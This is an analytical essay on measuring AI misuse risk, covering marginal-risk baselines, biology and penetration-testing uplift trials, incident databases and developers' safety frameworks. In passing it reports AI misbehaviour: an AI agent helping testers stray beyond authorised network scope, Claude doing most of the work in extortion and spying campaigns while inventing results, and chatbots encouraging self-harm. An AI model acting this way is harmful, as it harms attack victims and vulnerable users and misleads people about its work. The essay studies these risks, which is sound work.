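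Evidence from one stage can easily be mistaken for evidence from another. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the exercise attracted a lot of attention from policymakers. Goldstein and Sastry point out that it did not compare the chatbots with a search engine. It therefore showed that misuse was plausible, but not that chatbots had made it easier.

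### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, introduced marginal risk as a way to make that comparison. They measure the risk of intentional misuse against a baseline, such as web search or models that people can reach only through a developer's service:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk with only the baseline available.

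"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" defines marginal risk as the risk that open-weight models add to what already exists, but the definition works for any release. The paper says an analysis should cover the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily new defences could respond, and the remaining uncertainty. It examines seven misuse studies and finds six incomplete, but notes that this does not make them wrong. Their incompleteness does not show that the marginal risk is low either, and anyone who assumes it is low until a complete study appears has adopted a rule-in standard.

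How much a model appears to help attackers depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that out of 100 novices, 6 can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 10 can with a rival company's model, and 12 can with a new model. The new model adds six successes over the search engine but only two over the rival's model. The right baseline is whatever attackers would still have if the restriction went ahead. A developer deciding whether to restrict its own model should therefore count two, because the rival's model would still be available, while a government that could restrict both models should count six.

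If the baseline moves with each release, tests can also miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose every new model raises the novices' success rate by a tenth of its previous value. The first raises it from 6% to 6.6%, which looks negligible. After ten releases the rate is almost 16%, although no single release added more than about 1.5 percentage points. The same problem arises when two companies release equally capable models in the same week, because each could correctly say that its model added nothing to the other's.

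Each developer in these examples is right that holding back alone would achieve little. But the total increase is real, and only a restriction covering several developers could prevent it. Evaluators can detect that increase only if they keep comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before the first of these models, as well as with the latest rival.

Marginal risk can also grow after a model comes out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm an open-weight model could do later, because further training can weaken its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their own approach does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

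### A trial with 153 novices

Early uplift studies were small, and most involved no laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. The main study since then took place in a working laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.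 The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used only harmless materials and were not connected to one another. The main outcome measured was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
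|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Five people completed the core tasks without AI and four with it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells came close.

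The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this difference could still be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group reached the step. After seeing the data, the team added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

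Participants seem to have found the models less useful than one would expect from the models' benchmark scores. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and the AI group became less confident over the eight weeks that AI was helping them.

The trial did not cover everything an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, join the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

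### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed, which left the trial with much less power.

If the true success rate without AI is 6% and each group has 76 people, about five people in the internet group will succeed. The AI group would then need 13 successes, or 17%, for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used, a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. But if the true rate with AI were exactly 17%, about half of all such trials would fall short of 13 by chance. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the true rate with AI must be about 21%, or 16 successes on average.

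If AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would probably miss it. They calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, a trial would need roughly 310 people per group, four times as many as theirs had.

A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. The 95% interval for the core tasks runs from a drop of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, so the data are consistent with a harmful effect, no effect, or a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. Researchers first state the smallest effect that would worry them, and claim safety only if the data show that the real effect is smaller. The paper gives a fivefold increase as one example and recommends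 that trials have at least 95% power to detect it, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

By that standard, the trial by Hong and colleagues is quite informative. The upper end of its interval is a 2.62-fold increase, so it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to complete these tasks. It doesn't rule out a doubling, which might be enough to matter. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack, that 6% of them can do the laboratory work, and that other obstacles stop 99% of those who can. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1.2%. If AI doubles the 6%, the chance rises to about 2.4%. For an attack that does $20 billion of damage, AI adds $240 million a year in expected harm, and a restriction that cost $50 million and removed half of that harm would be well worth it.

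The ratio of the two success rates can also mislead. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by five, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but enables fifty times as many additional people to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it allows comparisons between different tasks. The absolute numbers are usually more important for deciding on a restriction.

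### Larger effects at a computer

AI appears to help much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people without biology training on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times "more accurate" is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that both groups took.

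The one exception shows how much the comparison group matters. For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the group without AI did about as well as the group with it (58% against 53%). If finding the right document is the hard part, giving it to everyone removes most of what AI could add. The result is only suggestive, because a fault in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected it.

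In cybersecurity, the best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in November. The trial recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and matched them in pairs by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

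Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got results on the network's protected internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, a difference too large to put down to chance. Testers with AI also found more weaknesses on average (15.3 against 5.6), although a tester without AI had the highest individual score. Fifteen testers with AI went outside the part of the network they had permission to attack, compared with two without it. This is more of a warning for legitimate users, since an attacker would not care about permission.

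These testers already had some skill, so the trial is weak evidence about novices. It also compared using AI with using none, although in a survey by the same team, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for such work in the previous year. The trial therefore measures what AI as a whole adds to human skill, not the marginal risk of releasing one more model to people who already have others. Measuring that risk would require a comparison group with last year's AI.

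### Why passing and failing mean different things

A single success in a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, and later failures don't change that. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. A better prompt, extra software, more attempts or further training can all reveal abilities that an earlier test missed. They suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a model that comes close to completing a dangerous task as if it had succeeded. They also note that AI companies are probably the best at bringing out hidden abilities, but have commercial reasons not to search thoroughly.

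In the cybersecurity trial, testing the AI agent alone would have understated the danger. When Yu and colleagues let the same agent attack the network by itself, it found 22 weaknesses and outscored the average tester with AI, but never got into an internal machine. Most of the people who worked with it did get in. The view in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model which fails is probably safe holds only if the testers have also had a capable person work with the model.

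A model can also perform worse with a person than alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. On one set of biology questions, the best model scored 61% by itself, while novices with AI scored 42%. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to have three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

Benchmarks can also overstate the practical danger. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by a co-author of the laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. That summer, novices in the trial who had access to o3 and several other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI. The benchmark questions came from experts, who used technical terms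 and knew which details mattered. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and written answers cannot supply manual skill.

Weak elicitation may not fully explain the novices' poor results. METR's essay points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. This suggests that more effort of the same kind would not have helped much, though it does not show what better training or software could have done.

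Red-teaming has a weakness similar to that of benchmarks, because an exercise often ends as soon as the model produces something harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues note that reports on these exercises rarely cover whether a user could have acted on the output or found it by ordinary means.

### How quickly results go out of date

Developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR's essay. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. By December, those models were more than a year old.

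A finding that a model is dangerous is likely to stay true for longer than a finding that it is safe. If a model gives novices a large advantage, a stronger successor with the same safeguards probably will too. But a model that gives no advantage may still have a successor that does, for example because it gives correct DNA sequences where the older model made mistakes. People may also get better at using AI, and other companies may build tools that make the same model more useful. So although the trial is good evidence about the summer of 2025, it is weak evidence for leaving a 2026 model unrestricted.

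Repeating such trials for every model would be difficult, since the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. METR's essay proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmarks for each model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would use past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looked worrying. Their method needs many comparable trials, and few exist so far. It might also fail where it is most needed, since high benchmark scores did not translate into laboratory success in 2025.

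The essay also limits its own proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which rules out models with public weights.

### Forecasts of what attackers would do

Trials leave out attackers' intentions and the obstacles outside the laboratory, so researchers have to rely on judgement for those. Parry, Williams and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, they asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

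Most forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it; the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists had the highest medians, 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the lowest, 8% and 16%. This was only one trial and the samples were small, so it doesn't prove that experts generally overestimate AI's effect, but it gives some reason for caution when a restriction rests only on specialists' opinions about what novices could do with AI.

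Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. This includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

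The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which newer models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the annual outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. It only about doubled, despite the fivefold increase in laboratory success, presumably because most of the other obstacles would remain. But that is still a large added risk. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk a year would add $4 billion in expected annual harm, so a $50 million restriction would pay for itself by preventing one-eightieth of that harm.

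Nobody can run a trial to check the outbreak forecasts, and people have misjudged attackers before. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

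## What a record without misuse can show

If a model with a dangerous capability has been available for three years and nobody has reported a misuse, that seems to count against restricting the capability. How much it counts depends on how often the misuse would happen if the fear were justified, and on whether anyone would notice it, recognise AI's part in it and report it.

### Where the records come from

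Researchers often draw on four public collections, which work in different ways.

| Collection | Who supplies the records | What counts | Duplicates | Size | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Anyone can submit a public source, and editors decide | A specific event with alleged harm or near harm | Editors add later sources to the existing record | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | See the MIT tracker |
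| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software collects news stories | Harm, or something that could plausibly lead to harm | Software groups similar stories | About 17,600 in September 2026 | No comparable figure |
| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone can submit, and reviewers decide | Incidents and controversies over AI, algorithms or automation | One entry can link to several sources | 1,478 in a 2026 dataset | No comparable figure |
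| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AIID | As in the AIID | As in the AIID | About 1,600 | 35% in an earlier version, and 57% for 2025 |

Editors of the AI Incident Database treat a news story as evidence of an event. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. The editors don't give a new incident number to a lawsuit or a second article about the same event. The roundup for August to October 2025 starts at Incident 1153 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and the one for May to July 2026 ends at Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so the editors added 466 records in a year.

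According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the stories about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to end up in a separate record, so a long-running story may count more than once.

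AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It accepts controversies, so it can include disputes in which nobody was harmed. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AIID and the OECD monitor without removing duplicates between them, so the total is not a count of separate events.

The MIT tracker uses language models to classify AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects no incidents of its own. In an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 426 incidents, of which 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97 covered everything else, including influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons. The severity ratings also call for caution. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker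 June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Incidents, hazards and cases in between

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes intentional misuse. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that it could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Near misses count as hazards.

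The OECD definitions and the AIID's rules can give different answers about the same case.

| Case | Under the OECD definitions | Under the AIID's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers show in a laboratory that a program can design nerve agents | Hazard | An "issue", which editors keep apart from incidents |
| A developer's own filter blocks a request for help with an attack | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not even a near harm |
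| A bank clerk stops a payment to a scammer who cloned a relative's voice | Hazard, unless the scam has already done some harm | Incident, because someone outside the system prevented the loss |

"Plausibly" is broad enough that a speech about possible misuse can count toward the same total as a real attack. In September 2026, for example, the OECD monitor's list (OECD) included a story headlined "China's Spy Chief Warns of AI-Driven National Security Threats".

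Because of how the AI Incident Database (AIID) treats blocked requests, it will probably contain no incidents if a filter stops all of a thousand serious attempts a year, just as it would if nobody had tried. Removing the filter could be disastrous in the first case, so an empty record is not a reason to lift a restriction if the restriction is why the record is empty.

### Why misuse goes missing

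Three of the four collections depend heavily on the news, and the tracker inherits the AIID's sources. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that such databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and are skewed towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that these databases over-represent large English-speaking AI companies.

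One editor's curiosity can change what an incident database shows. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and searched back through the local press. Many other small countries may have similar stories that no editor has looked for.

None of the collections counts how often people use AI without harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor's records rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts combine how willing people are to report, how much they use AI and how much harm each use causes. If incidents double while use triples, the number of incidents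 per use falls by a third. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, which may explain part of the rise.

Deliberate misuse is also harder to detect than most accidents because the person responsible tries to hide it. Even victims who know they were attacked may not know that AI was used. A phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. For this reason, the AIID's titles often include words like "purportedly", and some of those cases may not involve AI.

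Companies also hold information that outsiders never see, and a single company statement can add more cases to a count than years of news reports. One example concerns self-harm, which is not misuse. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 count must come from three broad accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, because the other nine records were individual cases or safety tests.

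*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI inflates the AI Incident Database's counts, while incidents that have become routine drop out of the news. The paper suggests that under-reporting is by far the larger effect.

### What zero rules out

Suppose misuses occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that somebody records every one. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is

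λ < 3/n.

Three years without misuse therefore rule out only rates above about one misuse a year. Ruling out a yearly rate of 0.5%, the threshold for restricting in the $20 billion example, would take about 600 years without misuse.

If people detect only a share d of misuses, the upper bound on the yearly rate after n years without a detected misuse becomes 3/(dn). If they detect one in ten, three such years exclude only rates above ten misuses a year, and excluding rates above 0.5% a year would take about 6,000 years.

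Growing use also weakens the evidence. If use has doubled each year, three years of records contain only as much use as 1.75 years at the current level, and the bound on misuse rises from 1 to about 1.7 cases a year. Counting several models separately doesn't help either. Ten models with three years each without misuse have a bound of 0.1 cases a year per model, but at that rate the ten together would still produce one case a year.

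The detection share d is hard to know. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, suggests using the overlap between independent sources to estimate what each one misses. Suppose one list has 100 events, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40% of the events on the first, so its 80 events are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 200. The method works badly for AI because the main collections of AI incidents use much of the same news. A story that reaches one is more likely to reach the others, and the overlap makes them look more complete than they are. If a type of misuse has no records, analysts also have to use a value of d estimated for some other harm.

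The 3/n bound uses nothing except the record. Someone with prior reasons for suspicion can combine them with the record, and the result then depends on what kind of danger they suspect. Here are two capabilities that each start with a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster:

- The first has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it causes a disaster in 25% of years. After three clean years, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.9%, and the yearly chance of disaster to about 0.2%.
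- The second has a 50% chance of being dangerous, but even then it causes a disaster in only 1% of years. After three clean years, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 49%, and the yearly chance of disaster is still about 0.5%.

If the developer can reverse the release, a restriction on the first capability that was only just justified before is no longer justified. Three years without observed misuse have hardly changed the case for restricting the second capability.

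A record without misuse is most informative about harms that would be frequent and visible. If critics expected 1,000 voice-cloning scams a year and 1% of such scams reached the news, there should be about ten reports. The chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000, so a single year without reports would be good evidence that the critics were wrong. The capability must also be widely available, because a clean record among fifty vetted laboratories is little evidence of what would happen if everyone had the model.

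Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm. They recommend making no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak that Parry and colleagues collected exceed this limit, since even the middle half of them spanned a factor of 200.

### GPT-2 and the quiet nine months

The best-known decision based partly on a lack of observed misuse concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

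When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. Nine months without an observed case would exclude rates above about four misuses a year if OpenAI would have noticed every one, but only rates above about 40 if it would have noticed one in ten. OpenAI had not yet released the full model during those months, so the record mostly covers weaker versions.

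The record was also incomplete. The Harvard student submitted the GPT-2 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme in late October 2019, about a week before OpenAI's announcement. The student admitted doing this, but a lobbyist who did the same thing would have had no reason to.

OpenAI also had evidence from researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' output. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. In August, two graduate students had also announced that they had trained a model of about the same size, so withholding OpenAI's model was preventing less and less.

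No disaster followed from GPT-2, but people later used better models for much of what OpenAI had feared. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, though none seemed to have reached a much larger audience as a result. By summer 2026 the AIID's new records included accounts linked to China that reportedly used ChatGPT to influence US debates on AI policy. They also included a tool, reportedly backed by Philip Morris, that generated responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules, which is close to what the student had demonstrated seven years earlier.

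OpenAI therefore predicted the kinds of misuse correctly but expected them from too early a model. Its caution made researchers who wanted the full version wait nine months. A permanent ban would have done much more harm, and it would have restricted a model that soon became obsolete. But anyone who concluded in 2019 that AI-written propaganda was a false alarm would have been relying on a record of models too weak to be very useful for it.

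### How cyber misuse arrived

In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers, predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper by automating skilled work. For several years there was little public evidence of attackers doing this. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mainly to research targets, translate documents and fix code. OpenAI thought its models gave the groups only limited, incremental help.

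Stronger evidence came in 2025, largely from the developers' own threat reports:

- In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another user with little skill had built ransomware with Claude's help and offered it for sale at $400 to $1,200.
- In October OpenAI put the number of malicious networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024 at more than 40.
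- In November Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work.

In 2026 the AIID recorded a ransomware operator reportedly driven by a language model, and an extortionist who reportedly used AI to break into a company's cloud account. Google also accused a group of using its Gemini model to build phishing sites.

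Threat reports contain information that journalists can rarely get. A developer can read an attacker's conversations with the model, see how much of the work the model did, and describe attempts that failed. Victims of data theft often stay silent, and some don't know that AI was involved. The public databases could hardly have recorded Anthropic's cases as AI misuse before Anthropic published them.

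The threat reports have biases of their own. Each developer sees only its own service, and none can watch people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Developers choose which cases to publish, and publishing a case can make them look vigilant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that company figures depend on how much the company invests in detection and include harms it prevented. A rise in reported cases may therefore mean more attacks or better monitoring. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, much of the evidence that attackers use AI in real operations comes from these company analyses.

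The evidence available in early 2024 was strong enough to justify monitoring accounts and closing those of attackers, but too weak to justify taking useful programming tools away from everyone. Suppose an analyst at the time expected AI to add five successful break-ins a year, each doing $10 million of damage. A monitoring programme that cost $10 million and stopped half of them would prevent $25 million of damage. It would also produce better evidence, and Anthropic later found its cases through this kind of monitoring. Withdrawing the models from programmers would have prevented at most $50 million of damage and cost far more than that, and attackers could have moved to open-weight models.

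A developer that waited for documented attacks before acting would have started too late, because 17 organisations had already lost data by August 2025. But the success of the 2018 prediction doesn't prove that predictions of misuse are generally reliable.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a way to learn about dangers before they kill anyone. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

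Partly in response, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes.

The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as a model. They note that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and they credit decades of improvements in safety systems and training. Near-miss reports can explain only part of that decline. Aviation and the OECD also use the word "incident" differently. The Partnership on AI explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone.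 The OECD would call the first a hazard and the second an incident.

Even aviation's reports are incomplete. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece gave fear of blame and career damage as reasons not to report. It also cites a US study in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports, which suggests that people report more after something has gone wrong. If the same is true of AI, reporting will be weakest before the first serious misuse, when it would be most valuable.

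No reporting system like NASA's covers the whole AI industry. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Reports required by law mostly cover serious harm and are not made public. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a compulsory government repository and a channel for engineers and whistleblowers to report failures anonymously. Incident reporting in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also covers events that could have caused harm but didn't.

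Misuse is harder to report than a flying error. A pilot who nearly crashes will want to report it to prevent another crash. An attacker who nearly succeeds wants to try again, so the reports would have to come from developers, banks, laboratories and intended victims. A developer that reports many blocked attempts may also seem more dangerous than a rival that never looked for any.

Such reports would still be valuable because they help estimate the risk when no harm has been recorded. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 400 requests a year for help with a biological weapon, and tests show that it catches 99% of them. About four a year then get through. If other obstacles stop 99% of those, the chance of an attack is about 4% a year, eight times the 0.5% threshold. But many of the 400 may be from students, novelists or researchers testing the filter. If only one in twenty is from a serious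 attacker, the chance falls to 0.2%, which is below the threshold. Finding out which figure is closer would require investigating who sent the requests, and usually only the developer has the account records needed to start.

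## The evidence AI developers require of themselves

A few companies hold most of the test results and account records that bear on misuse, and they also decide whether to restrict their own models. The largest developers have published frameworks in which they explain when they will do so. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. None of the thresholds requires anyone to have misused a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards even if those harms "have never been realized".

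### What counts as a dangerous ability

OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the AI to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be impossible to cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided in April 2025 that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and now handles political manipulation through its ordinary usage rules.

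Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two misuse thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons, and none for cyberattacks.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Maintains its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, vetted exemptions and security controls |
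| Anthropic: novel weapons | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Applies equally strong protections to more uses, and advises policymakers on early detection |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known threats | Adds safeguards before release, and security controls |
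| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish with no human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Adds safeguards before release, and security controls |
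| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Adds safeguards and security, and writes a safety case |
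| Google: lower "tracked" level for the same weapons | Help the same people enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Assesses the risk and adds proportionate safeguards |
| Google: cybersecurity | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Adds safeguards and security, and writes a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

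The companies mostly measure these abilities against a fixed baseline in the past, which keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, as first published in February 2025, works backwards from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta said it would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario and it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold hard to meet, because a model that only matched its rivals would not qualify. If a model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would keep it in-house until safeguards had lowered the risk.

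Chinese companies have published much less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies specify who is accountable for them, and none is Chinese. However, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks it considers intolerable. When the laboratory tested recent models, it found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

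### Who has to prove what

A developer has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. The burden of proof can differ between these two decisions.

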